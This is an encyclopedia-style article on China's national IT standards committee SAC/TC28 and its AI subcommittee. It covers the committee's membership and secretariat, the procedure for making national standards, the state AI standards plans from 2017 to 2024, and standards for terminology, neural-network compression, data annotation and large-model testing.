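# SAC/TC28 and its AI subcommittee: China's national AI standards committee

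## The committee, its secretariat and how a national standard is made

SAC/TC28, the National Information Technology Standardization Technical Committee, drafts China's national standards for information technology. SAC is the Standardization Administration of China, the state body that approves national standards and oversees the technical committees that write them. TC28 was set up in 1983 and covers everything from information processing and storage to the design and testing of whole systems. It has had an artificial intelligence (AI) subcommittee, SAC/TC28/SC42, since April 2020.

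TC28 is also a mirror committee, which means it follows an international committee and prepares China's positions for it. Its counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. The AI subcommittee's counterpart is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (ISO/IEC SC 42), the international committee for AI standards. According to SESEC's *Report on SAC/TC28 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), TC28 mirrors all of JTC 1 except the subcommittees SC 27 (information security) and SC 32 (data management). By July 2025 TC28 had 20 subcommittees, 24 working groups and more than 2,000 member organisations, and had produced 1,631 national standards. SESEC, the Seconded European Standardisation Expert in China, is a project funded by the European Commission, the EFTA secretariat and Europe's standards organisations, and its staff sit in on many of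 these meetings.

A technical standard fixes details that many parties have to share, such as the meaning of a term, the format of a file, or the way to run a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. A law imposes duties, usually in general words, and sets penalties for breaching them. For example, a regulation can require a chatbot's provider to keep its answers accurate without specifying how to measure accuracy, and a standard can then define the measurement. Most standards carry no penalty of their own. Whether a company has to follow one depends on the standard's type and on whether other rules, contracts or customers require it.

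According to SESEC's *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC. Some accounts name SAC's parent body, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), instead of SAC. The committee's leadership reflects the ministry's influence. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* reports that when the committee began its fifth term on 29 May 2026, with 114 members, its chair was Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of MIIT.

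The roster in SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists five vice chairs: three MIIT officials, one person from the Equipment Development Department of the Central Military Commission, and one from the regulator of the defence industry. (The account of the May meeting also lists a SAC department head, Liu Hongsheng, as a vice chair, but the roster omits him.) Civilian universities hold 20 of the 114 places, and people from the armed forces, their academies and the Central Military Commission hold 13. Most large Chinese technology companies have a seat, including Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and iFlytek, as do state banks, oil companies and power grids. Two members work for Chinese subsidiaries of American companies, Microsoft and AMD. The military presence is consistent with Article 23 of China's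 Standardization Law, which calls for the sharing of standards between civilian and military use.

### A ministry's institute as secretariat

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), an institute under MIIT, runs the secretariats of both TC28 and the AI subcommittee. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, dates its founding to 1963 in a profile titled *China Electronics Standardization Institute*. AI is a small part of CESI's work. SESEC's *Who is who in the Chinese standardization* credits CESI with 17 national technical committees and 14 working groups, and the institute also does testing, measurement and certification for the electronics industry.

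CESI therefore has two roles. As secretariat, it serves a committee of companies, universities and agencies, and is supposed to bring them to agreement. As an institute of the ministry, it helps MIIT make industrial policy. The same people appear in both roles. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 First Standard Week in July 2025* reports that CESI's president, Yang Xudong, presented TC28's work report that month. A week earlier, according to SESEC, Yang had reported on behalf of the National AI Standardization General Group, which was set up in 2018 to plan AI standards and assign them to committees. The 2026 roster lists a Yang Xudong, this time as an official of MIIT's Department of Electronic Information and a vice chair of TC28. The committee's secretary-general, Liu Xiangang, is a vice president of CESI.

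Because of this closeness, a priority in a ministry plan can reach a working group within weeks, through people who already know the subject. But it also leaves little separation between those who set the policy, those who organise the drafting and those who later test products against the standard. SAC is the main check, because it decides which projects start and which texts become national standards.

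### Which standards bind

China's Standardization Law recognises national, sector, local, association and enterprise standards. The legislature adopted the law in 1988 and revised it in 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People’s Republic of China*. Three kinds of national document and two kinds of non-national document matter for AI.

| Kind | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
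| GB, mandatory national standard | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding: nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails it |
| GB/T, voluntary national standard | SAC | The state encourages its use |
| GB/Z, national technical guidance document | SAC | Guidance, for technology that is still developing |
| Sector standard | A ministry, for its own industry | Voluntary |
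| Association standard | A registered industry association or similar body | Voluntary; members can agree to apply it |

Only GB standards are binding on their own. According to SESEC's *Chinese Standardization*, China had 2,111 of them at the end of 2019, compared with 36,877 voluntary national standards and 62,262 sector standards. GB standards are legally limited to protecting health, the safety of life and property, national security and the environment, and to meeting the basic needs of economic and social management. The AI subcommittee's national projects in SESEC's 2025 and 2026 reports are all GB/T or GB/Z.

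A voluntary standard can still become binding on a company once it declares that it follows the standard. Articles 27 and 36 of the law, in SESEC's English text, *Standardization Law of People’s Republic of China* (2017), require a company to disclose which standards it follows and to ensure that its products meet them, and make it liable under civil law if they do not. The rules on national standards also encourage the use of voluntary standards in government procurement, infrastructure and basic public services, so a supplier who wants such a contract may have to follow them in practice.

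A document's status can also change. Experts at the AI subcommittee's meetings in December 2025 told SESEC's observers that guidance documents on AI agents and consumer devices might become voluntary or even mandatory national standards after a trial period. SESEC now advises foreign companies not to judge a Chinese standard by its current class, because GB/Z documents increasingly serve as a first step towards formal standards and perhaps towards conditions for entering the market.

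The clearest AI case so far is GB/T 46347-2025, a voluntary standard for assessing how well an organisation manages AI risks. CESI has announced pilot assessments against it in the software, internet, finance and defence industries. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* predicts that state-linked and large private customers will start asking suppliers for such an assessment. However, SESEC's job includes promoting European and international standards in China, and the update names no tender or buyer that already asks for one. Such requests are still plausible, because a purchasing department can add the assessment to its requirements without a new law.

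### From proposal to publication

The procedure comes from a regulation that SAMR issued in September 2022. The regulation took effect on 1 March 2023 and replaced rules from 1990. *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024) describes it as a full revision that dropped many planned-economy measures. SESEC's *Administrative Measures for National Standards (2022)* (2022), an English translation, gives the following steps for a voluntary national standard.

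1. Anyone may propose a standard: a government department, a company, an association, a research institute or a private citizen. The proposal can go to a ministry, to SAC or directly to the technical committee.
2. If the proposal passes an assessment of whether the standard is needed and feasible, the committee sends it to the responsible ministry or industry association for review and then applies to SAC. The application already contains a draft text, along with a comparison with foreign and international standards.
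3. SAC has a specialised review institution assess the application and invites public comment on the project, generally for at least 30 days. If SAC approves, it issues a project plan. The plan gives the project its number and starts the clock.
4. The committee organises a drafting group, which has to be expert and "broadly representative". The group writes the draft and an explanatory document covering its test results, its reasons for following or not following an international standard, and how it dealt with serious objections.
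5. The draft goes online for public comment, generally for at least 60 days, and the committee revises it in the light of the replies.
6. The committee holds a review meeting on the technical content and votes under separate rules for technical committees. A draft that fails goes back for amendment, and if no consensus emerges the committee can ask SAC to end the project.
7. The ministry or industry association looks at the final text and passes it to SAC. The review institution checks the procedure, the content, the handling of objections and the fit with laws and industrial policy. SAC then approves the standard, numbers it and publishes it by announcement.

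The ministry sees a TC28 project twice, before SAC approves the plan and again before it approves the text. Both times, the papers come from a secretariat inside the ministry's own institute. Outsiders also have two chances to contribute, and the first probably matters more because the drafting group has not yet settled the scope and definitions. After publication, the standard takes effect following a transition period, and a review generally follows within five years.

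A voluntary standard should take no more than 18 months from the project plan to the submission of the final text, with one possible extension of up to six months. For a mandatory standard, the limit is 24 months, with an extension of up to 12.

The project number shows where a standard stands in this process. In 20231740-T-469, the project that became GB/T 46347-2025, 2023 is the year of the plan, 1740 is a serial number, and T marks a voluntary standard (a guidance document has Z instead). The final 469 is most likely the code of the body in charge of the project, which would be SAC. It isn't specific to AI or TC28, because natural-gas projects in the *List of GB standards plan 2022*, from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), have numbers ending in the same digits. Once SAC approves the text, the project number is replaced by a standard number, made up of the class (GB/T), a serial number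 (46347) and the year of issue (2025).

SAC published this standard on 5 October 2025, between 21 and 33 months after it issued the plan, depending on the month in 2023 when it did so. The project may still have met the 18-month limit, which covers only the time up to submission and not the later checks by the ministry and the review institution. The drafting was evidently over by July 2025, when the working group on trustworthy AI counted the project, still under its plan number, among the standards whose use it meant to promote, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025).

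Guidance documents move faster. At the same July meeting, the drafters of three guidance documents on AI models for industry had nine months to finish. A series on connecting AI agents to each other went from SAC's 2025 plan to publication as GB/Z 185-2026 by early June 2026. This speed suits a technology that changes every few months, but it gives outsiders less time to notice a draft and object to it.

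### Who writes the drafts

Working groups under the AI subcommittee do most of the writing, and their leaders come from institutes, universities and companies. For example, CESI leads the group for basic standards, which dates from August 2020 and handles terminology and management systems. SESEC lists deputies from Tsinghua University and the telecommunications company ZTE. A published standard names its drafting units, which are the companies, institutes and universities that helped to write it, and companies value being listed.

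In July 2025 the AI subcommittee had 62 expert members and 602 member companies, and 106 of its experts had registered with ISO/IEC SC 42. In 2024 it added 7 expert members and 23 internationally registered experts, and held nearly 50 meetings.

Two SESEC accounts of the same July meeting give different numbers of working groups. The detailed report gives 27, of which 12 were new in 2024: ten for particular industries, one for test benchmarks and one for regional development. The shorter account mentions reports from "all 17 working groups". It may leave out the ten new industry groups, which would explain the difference, though neither text confirms this. The figure of 27 is safer because it comes with an organisation chart and a breakdown.

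Foreign companies take part, but rarely. Siemens was the only one to work on Parts 1 and 2 of GB/T 45288, the national standards for large AI models, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). That report dates their publication to 29 December 2025, but the cover of SAMR and SAC's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model—Part 2* (2025) shows 28 February 2025. It is unclear from this example whether other foreign companies were refused or never applied. A foreign developer that doesn't sell its models in China has little reason to send engineers to Beijing to work on a Chinese test method. Siemens has more reason to take part because it has a large industrial business in the country.

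The enterprise AI maturity model, a scheme for grading how far a company has got in adopting AI, shows more clearly what Chinese companies can gain from early involvement. It began as an association standard, released in January 2025, that drew on ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Under the 2022 rules, an association standard that has worked well and deserves nationwide use can become a national one. By October 2025 the model had its own national project, 20255438-T-469, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among the companies leading it. The draft sets requirements for strategy, resources, application, management and efficiency.

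Nine months is a short trial for a model meant to grade companies in every industry. SESEC calls it China's first cross-industry model of this kind and expects it to influence how companies rank against one another. Huawei and Alibaba Cloud also sell the computing and AI services that a company would buy to raise its grade. The companies that will be graded therefore have good reason to read the draft closely during public comment, though this commercial interest does not make the criteria wrong.

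A draft standard can still face difficulties when well-known organisations help write it. On 14 April 2026, the subcommittee's working groups for chips and for computing held a joint workshop in Beijing, where more than 80 experts from 50 organisations reviewed ten drafts. Seven were guidance documents, two were voluntary national standards and one was a sector standard. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, led the drafting of several of them.

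SESEC reports that one of the guidance drafts, 20257133-Z-469, met an overwhelmingly negative reaction at the workshop because it called for more than many major chip producers could deliver. The draft proposes a single programming framework for "heterogeneous" systems, which combine ordinary processors, graphics processors and specialised AI accelerators. Programmers now often have to rewrite code when they move from one maker's chip to another's, and a shared framework could save them much of that work. It would also help Chinese chip makers, each of which has a small software base of its own, but the makers would have to build support for it into their products.

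The episode suggests that working groups can resist a draft even when it is already on the national plan. Nobody at the workshop seems to have treated the text as settled, and the companies that would have to build what it described told the drafters they could not. Arguments over scope are also common. In July 2025 members of the computing group disputed the names of several standards and whether certain specifications belonged in them, and comments on the three industrial-model drafts extended to their titles and key definitions. SESEC reads the large share of guidance documents among the chip drafts as a sign that the technology is immature, and also as an attempt by the subcommittee to claim the subject before other committees do. Both can be true, because a guidance document (GB/Z) is an easy way to claim a subject while leaving its content open.

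### Voice and emotion interfaces before the AI subcommittee

TC28 was writing AI standards under other names well before 2020. Zhao (2020), written when the AI subcommittee was new, lists where this work had been done. TC28's user interface subcommittee had groups for voice, gesture and brain-computer interaction, a separate subcommittee covered biometrics, and the groups for big data, cloud computing and the internet of things also contributed. AI was then mostly a feature of a product, such as a speaker that understood speech, and TC28 classified it with the product's interface.

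The main result of the work on voice interfaces was the GB/T 36464 series, which specifies requirements and test methods for speech-operated systems, with separate parts for smart homes, customer service, mobile devices and vehicles. The committee's work on affective computing led to an international series, ISO/IEC 30150, which specifies a general model for user interfaces that recognise a person's emotional state and adapt to it.

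## The state plans that created and steer the AI subcommittee, 2017 to 2024

AI standards became a state priority in July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan is best known for its aim of national leadership in AI by 2030, but its goals for 2020 included having initial AI technology standards in place. Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018), in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*, counted 24 uses of the Chinese word for "standards" in the plan and 26 of the word for "policy".

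The plan's main passage on standards comes late, under a heading shared with intellectual property. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project that translates Chinese technology policy, lists security, availability, interoperability and traceability as the four principles for AI standards. The State Council wanted standards for the basics of AI, connecting systems, uses in industry, network security and privacy. It told industry associations to speed up work on self-driving vehicles and service robots. It also encouraged AI companies to join or lead international standards work to promote Chinese products abroad. Elsewhere in the plan, it called for stronger military and civilian AI standards systems.

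The passage doesn't specify which committee should write the general standards. The State Council put a Ministry of Science and Technology office in charge of carrying out the plan as a whole, but the standards work went to SAC and MIIT, which already ran TC28.

### The General Group and the first white paper

SAC set up the General Group in January 2018, together with an Expert Advisory Group. Synced (2018), a technology news site, reported the announcement alongside the release of a white paper on AI standardization. According to SESEC, the General Group's mandate comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, and it has three tasks:

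1. to plan the national system of AI standards and the policies for it;
2. to decide which committee handles which technical content;
3. to create a way of turning basic standards into standards for particular industries.

The second task matters because an AI standard can fall under more than one committee. For example, a standard for a voice assistant in a car could belong with speech interfaces, with vehicles or, if it concerns the recordings, with data security. The General Group can decide which committee takes the standard before two of them start drafting it. The Expert Advisory Group serves as the General Group's think tank.

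CESI compiled the white paper with guidance from departments of SAC and MIIT. The preface to *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper*, as translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is mostly about competition. CESI argued that China's existing standards were too scattered to support the whole field, and that no other country had a complete system either. It said China and the rest of the world were "basically on the same starting line", so a fast start could win China the "commanding heights" of standards.

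The white paper sorts AI standards into five layers: foundations, platforms and support, key technologies, products and services, and applications. A sixth category, safety and ethics, applies to all five. CESI named 23 standards as urgent, and an appendix lists 200 that were published, under development or proposed. Ding and colleagues noted that 20 of these were on their way to adoption by ISO and IEC in early 2018, 19 of them in biometrics and one in robotics.

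Ding and colleagues found four ethical principles in the text: human interests, liability, transparency, and the "consistency of rights and responsibilities". The last balances a company's duty to make its AI systems transparent against its right to keep trade secrets. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, from the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, lists all but transparency. This is probably because the passage treats transparency as part of liability.

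CESI argued that existing consent rules did not cover AI that infers more about people than they had agreed to disclose, and it called for a new regulatory framework for such cases. It also wanted AI systems that directly affect human safety to be regulated and assessed. In the safety passages of DigiChina's *Translation*, CESI pointed out that the participants in one AI technology may come from countries with different rules, and it urged China to promote universal principles and standards.

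#### How much influence did companies have?

Ding and colleagues gave a lot of weight to companies. They observed that most of the white paper's drafters came from the private sector, and that it had no counterpart to the civil society groups leading such discussions in the United States, such as the AI Now Institute. Their table of contributors supports the first point. Of the 30 organisations in it, 21 are companies, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM, Intel and Panasonic. (One of the 21, China Telecom, is state-owned.)

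Ding and colleagues saw commercial reasons for this interest. A company that owns a patent needed to meet a standard can collect royalties from everyone who makes products that follow it. Standards can also make products from different companies work together, and tests for facial recognition or robots could prevent accidents that turn the public against the technology. But they warned that an assertive approach could lock in particular technologies and stifle competition.

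However, a list of contributors does not show who decided what. CESI drafted the white paper under guidance from government departments, and Ding and colleagues expected Chinese success abroad to favour "government-driven technical organizations" over independent groups. The text's protection of trade secrets is the clearest sign of company interests, though a ministry that wanted a strong AI industry could have added it without lobbying. The white paper is better evidence that the state and large companies shared an agenda in 2018 than that either controlled the other.

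### The 2019 report on ethical risks

The General Group published its *AI Ethical Risks Analysis Report* in April 2019. The report groups the risks by source: algorithms, data, the uses people make of AI, and longer-term effects such as those on employment. Its two main principles, which closely follow the 2018 white paper, are that AI should serve the fundamental interests of humanity and that both developers and users should have clear responsibilities. MERICS (2021) includes the report in a timeline of Chinese AI ethics documents from government, academia and industry.

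Later standards work addressed AI ethics. In 2021 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued practical guidelines on the ethical security risks of AI. SESEC says they set out preventive measures for research and development, design and manufacture, deployment, and use. The state's 2020 plan for AI standards has a category for ethics, and the 2024 plan lists ethical risk assessment, fairness, explainability and ethics review as topics for standards. It is hard to say how much of this came from the 2019 report, because the white paper had already raised most of the same issues and the science ministry issued its own AI governance principles in 2019.

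### A subcommittee and a plan in the same summer

TC28 set up the AI subcommittee in April 2020. According to Zhao, the subcommittee is responsible for national AI standards on basic content, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. This remit covers almost any general AI standard, including many on safety.

The subcommittee began with four projects: AI terminology, a technical framework for knowledge graphs (databases that store facts as links between things), the representation and compression of neural networks, and the provision of computing resources on AI platforms. All four have project numbers from 2019, so SAC had approved them before the subcommittee existed.

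The subcommittee started with the foundations and key technologies, whereas Ding and colleagues had expected substantial Chinese contributions to concentrate on products and applications, where companies such as Alibaba and Tencent had the most experience. Neural network representation, compression and knowledge graphs were also among China's proposals to ISO/IEC SC 42 at its first meeting, in Beijing in April 2018, so the national and international work ran in parallel from early on.

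The first plenary took place in Beijing on 6 August 2020. Wu (2020) reports that more than 70 experts attended in person and another 300 online. The meeting created a general working group and four research groups:

- models and algorithms
- chips and systems
- products and services
- trustworthiness

The general group is probably CESI's group for basic standards, which dates from the same day. Companies led other groups. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Product and Service Working Group* names an employee of the phone maker Xiaomi as the group's leader, with deputies from Tencent and the facial recognition company CloudWalk. For the rest of 2020, the subcommittee planned to recruit members, start proposals on evaluating AI models and convert Chinese national standards into international ones faster.

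The state's first detailed plan for AI standards appeared three days after the plenary. Five bodies issued it: SAC, CAC (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the economic planning agency), the Ministry of Science and Technology, and MIIT. CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2021) divides AI standards into eight parts: basic standards, supporting technologies, software and hardware platforms, general key technologies, specialised key technologies, products and services, industry applications, and security and ethics. The industry applications cover 16 fields, from manufacturing and healthcare to public security, courts and gaming.

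The 2020 Guidelines called for a clear overall design and preliminary research on more than 20 key standards by 2021. By 2023, they called for an "initially established" AI standards system, starting with data, algorithms, systems and services, and a platform for testing and verifying standards. The 2023 goal would be easy to meet, because the issuers never said how many standards an initial system needed.

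The 2020 Guidelines cover security in much more detail than ethics. They split security and privacy into six areas, from algorithms and data to products such as smart door locks, and name standards to write in each. Ethics gets a short paragraph about the effects of AI on morality and the legal order, with healthcare, transport and emergency rescue as the main fields to study. A drafting group could start on the subjects listed for security, but for ethics it would first have to decide what a standard could measure.

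In July 2021, CESI published a second white paper. The General Group and the AI subcommittee officially guided this edition, replacing the SAC department that had guided the first. The preface in CSET's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists five additions: an analysis of the industry from chips to applications, internationally recognised models of an AI system's life cycle and ecosystem, a review of the main standards organisations, a detailed list of standards based on the 2020 Guidelines, and recommendations for further work. The number of contributing institutions rose to 57, and they included the surveillance camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft and IBM.

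The second white paper also links standards to particular weaknesses in the industry. For example, CESI complained that AI computing hardware built for different uses had different instruction sets and designs, and that no uniform standard existed to make it compatible. The guidance draft that chip makers attacked at the April 2026 workshop addressed a closely related problem. A state-backed white paper can therefore raise an issue years before companies agree on how to resolve it.

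### The 2021 Outline and "China Standards 2035"

The National Standardization Development Outline of October 2021 ranks above all these documents because the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued it together. It covers standards for the whole economy and mentions AI only briefly, as one of several technologies that need standards research. Its goals for 2025 include cutting the average time to write a national standard to less than 18 months. In line with this goal, SAMR's 2022 rules set an 18-month limit for voluntary standards.

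"China Standards 2035" was a research project, though many foreign accounts use the name for the Outline. SAC and the Chinese Academy of Engineering began the project in 2018 to study what a long-term standards strategy should contain, and it ended in early 2020. Some commentators then expected a government plan with the same title, but the state published the Outline, which drew on the research and sets goals for 2025 and 2035. Ministries have to carry out the Outline, whereas the project could only make recommendations. Both the draft and the final text of the 2024 plan for AI standards cite the Outline as a basis, and neither mentions the project.

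### The 2024 Guidelines and their targets for 2026

MIIT's Science and Technology Department published a draft of a new plan in January 2024. The public had two weeks to comment, compared with the 60 days a draft national standard generally gets. MIIT, CAC, NDRC and SAC issued the final text, dated 5 June 2024. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which had helped issue the 2020 Guidelines, was not among them. A 2023 government reorganisation had moved some of its responsibilities for high-tech industry to MIIT, which may explain its absence.

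The final text, in CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2025), has seven categories:

| Category | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Basic standards | Terminology, testing, management, sustainability |
| Basic support | Data, chips, computing centres, development software |
| Key technologies | Large models, AI agents, computer vision, embodied AI |
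| Products and services | Robots, vehicles, mobile devices, digital humans |
| New-style industrialization | AI in design, production, marketing and management |
| Industry applications | Cities, energy, finance, education, healthcare |
| Safety and governance | Security testing, content labels, fairness, ethics review |

Much of this reflects changes in the technology since 2020. The 2024 Guidelines added separate entries for large models, AI agents and embodied AI (AI that acts through a physical body, such as a robot), replacing the 2020 entries for quantum and brain-inspired computing. Courts, public security and gaming also disappeared from the list of applications. A committee that wants to write a standard in those fields can no longer cite the plan for support, although the plan doesn't forbid it.

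The four bodies' targets for 2026 were at least 50 new national and sector standards, Chinese participation in at least 20 international standards, and more than 1,000 companies promoting and applying standards. The targets are modest in that they measure activity. MIIT can count its own sector standards towards the 50, a committee can meet the target with standards that few companies use, and "participation" in an international standard can range from leading the project to sending an expert to comment on it.

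A comparison with CSET's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a translation of the January draft, shows three substantive changes.

The first is the greater weight on manufacturing. The draft had six categories and listed smart manufacturing as one application among many, alongside smart homes and smart cities. The final text drops smart homes from the list and gives smart manufacturing its own category, new-style industrialization, the government's term for upgrading industry with new technology. The category covers research and design, pilot testing, production, marketing and operations management, as well as the raw materials, equipment and consumer goods industries.

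MIIT's draft also had a fourth target, omitted from the final text, that at least 60% of projects on key general technologies and their applications should produce standards. The 2021 Outline had set a similar target of more than 50% by 2025 for science and technology projects in general. The final text still says that standards and innovation should be more closely linked, but it gives no figure for measuring this.

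The last change was to who coordinates the work. The draft assigned the General Group to guide companies and research institutes, under SAC and MIIT. The final text doesn't name the General Group and says only that China should "establish and improve technical organizations" for AI standards. The General Group continued to operate, and CESI's president presented its work report in July 2025. But the new wording left room for other committees, and in December 2024 MIIT announced its own, MIIT/TC1, with a different ministry institute as its secretariat.

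Other apparent differences come from translation. CSET's English versions give the target for new standards as "at least 50" in the draft and "over 50" in the final text, but the original *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024) says 50 or more. The last category is translated as "security and governance" in one version and "safety and governance" in the other because the Chinese word *anquan* means both. The category's content barely changed between January and June. It covers security throughout an AI system's life cycle, tests of robustness and reliability, and methods for assessing fairness and ethical risk.

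## The technical standards, from terminology to AI agents, 2022 to 2026

The AI subcommittee's first national standards, published in 2022 and 2023, cover terminology, computing resources, knowledge graphs and neural networks. From 2025 the subcommittee turned to standards for testing large models, grading consumer devices and connecting AI agents.

### Terms, hardware and knowledge graphs

SAC published the terminology standard, GB/T 41867-2022, on 12 October 2022. *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), a glossary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, quotes several of its definitions. The standard defines machine learning as "the process of optimising model parameters through computational techniques" so that the model's behaviour reflects data or experience. It defines deep learning as a method of creating rich layered representations by training neural networks with many hidden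 layers.

Both definitions closely match those in ISO/IEC 22989, which ISO and IEC had published three months earlier as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022). SESEC lists terminology as one of two subjects on which the subcommittee has adopted ISO/IEC SC 42's work. But GB/T 41867 differs in places. For example, it defines "AI cluster", which is not among the general AI terms in ISO/IEC 22989, as a collection of AI computing units under unified control. The addition makes sense for a committee that also writes hardware standards.

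The 2022 entry for neural networks also updates a Chinese standard from 2006. That standard described units that each apply a non-linear function to their inputs, and noted that some networks were meant to simulate neurons. The new entry describes layers of neurons joined by adjustable weights, and notes that most research no longer follows the biological inspiration.

The Tsinghua glossary defines "artificial intelligence" by quoting CESI's 2018 white paper instead of the standard. The white paper describes AI as simulating and extending human intelligence. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system without comparing it to humans, as an engineered system that produces outputs, such as forecasts or decisions, for objectives set by people.

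A terminology standard has most of its effect through the standards that cite it. ISC's *政务大模型通用技术与应用支撑能力要求* (2025), an association standard for AI models in government offices, lists the terminology standard GB/T 41867 as essential for applying it, along with GB/T 42018-2022, which specifies the computing resources of an AI platform. The subcommittee's other early standard, GB/T 42131-2022, sets out a technical framework for knowledge graphs. The subcommittee's knowledge graph group has since added a protocol for exchanging knowledge and a performance test for application platforms.

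### Storing and compressing a neural network

GB/T 42382.1-2023 offers a common way to represent and compress convolutional neural networks, the kind long used for image recognition. Software frameworks save trained networks in different formats, so a network built in one may not run in another. The files can also be too large for a phone or a camera.

A file for such a network must record its layers, the connections between them, and its weights, the numbers learned in training. The weights usually take up most of the space, so compression focuses on them. An encoder can round the weights to a few distinct values, and a decoder then restores approximate weights before the network runs.

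Suppose, using illustrative numbers that don't come from the standard, that a layer has six weights: 0.48, −0.51, 0.02, 0.97, −0.03 and 0.52. At the common precision of 32 bits each, they take up 192 bits. An encoder divides each weight by 0.5 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 1, −1, 0, 2, 0 and 1. There are only four different values, so each weight needs just two bits, and all six take up 12. Storing the step size of 0.5 takes another 32 bits. A decoder multiplies by 0.5 and gets 0.5, −0.5, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5, at most 0.03 away from the originals. In a layer with a million weights, the 32 bits for the step size are negligible, and the file shrinks to about a sixteenth of its original size.

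Rounding can make a network less accurate, and the loss can't be measured from the reduction in file size. In September 2024 SESEC reported that the subcommittee had drafted two sector standards, one for testing the performance of compressed networks and one on converting networks between formats.

### Training data and its labels

GB/T 42755-2023 sets out a procedure for annotating data, which means adding the labels a model learns from, such as "cat" on a photograph. The 2025 standard for evaluating large models requires its test data to follow the same procedure.

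In April 2025 SAMR and SAC issued two data standards for generative AI from TC260, the cybersecurity committee, which took effect on 1 November. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能数据标注安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45674, covers the security of annotation platforms, the rules given to annotators, and annotators' training and management. SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), or GB/T 45652, sets separate requirements for pre-training data, from which a model learns general patterns, and for the fine-tuning data that later adapts it.

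A third committee, TC609, handles general data standards. According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), its part of the AI work is to set standards for classifying and evaluating high-quality datasets and for formatting training data. SESEC reports that Yang Lei of CESI told the AI subcommittee in December 2025 that China's general-purpose models relied largely on high-quality datasets from abroad, plus limited Chinese text from sources such as online encyclopedias and forums.

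The division between the committees isn't strict. The AI subcommittee has its own projects on trustworthy datasets, datasets for steel industry models, and data quality for robots. A company that prepares training data may therefore have to consult standards from all three.

### Adopting an international standard

The subcommittee can also adopt an international standard instead of drafting its own. Under identical adoption, SAC publishes the international standard as a national one with its technical content unchanged. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, which specifies how an organisation should set up, run and keep improving a management system for AI. An auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how the organisation manages its AI work and doesn't show that any particular model is accurate or safe.

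NDLS's *人工智能 管理体系*, a record in an online standards library, dates China's national project for an AI management system standard to 30 December 2022, almost a year before ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023. The Chinese version followed as GB/T 45081-2024. The early start probably shortened the delay between the two standards, since Chinese experts could follow the drafts in ISO/IEC SC 42.

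Identical adoption helps companies that work in several countries, because one set of internal procedures can meet both the Chinese and the international standard. But there have been only two such adoptions, while CESI counted 81 standards in ISO/IEC SC 42's programme in mid-2025, some of them unfinished. The Chinese subcommittee's basic standards group has made faster adoption a priority.

### Testing large models

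GB/T 45288 is the subcommittee's main series on large models. Part 2, SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), explains that the series was needed because developers in China and abroad had produced more than a hundred large models and rankings, and users could not easily judge between them. Part 1 sets out a reference architecture and general technical requirements, Part 2 covers test metrics and methods, and Part 3 defines maturity levels for the services built on a model. The subcommittee is drafting further parts on computer vision, multimodal, code and speech models.

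Part 2 was almost certainly published on 28 February 2025, although a later SESEC report gives a December date. The foreword describes Parts 1 and 3 as already published, and in July SESEC had already counted all three parts as published.

Part 2 lists 46 typical tasks, 30 for understanding and 16 for generating content. They range from sorting texts to making videos with sound. For a text model, 12 tasks are basic, including translation, summarising and multi-turn dialogue. Mathematics, code and long documents count as enhanced abilities, which a tester examines only after the model has passed the basic tasks. However, Part 2 sets no pass mark, so the tester or customer has to choose one.

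Each ability needs at least 200 test items. The tester runs the whole set three times and averages the results. For many understanding tasks the result is accuracy, the share of correct answers. For others Part 2 uses the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the items a model flags are right) with recall (how many of the right items it flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

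Suppose 50 of 200 messages are complaints. A model flags 40 messages, and 30 of those are complaints. It also correctly leaves 140 messages unflagged, so its accuracy is 85%. Its precision is 75%, its recall 60% and its F1 score about 67%. A model that flagged nothing would still be 75% accurate, but its recall would be zero. Part 2 warns that accuracy is unreliable when one class is much larger than the other.

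With only 200 items, small differences between models mean little. A score of 85% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Running the same items three times evens out random variation in the model's answers but doesn't make the sample of questions larger.

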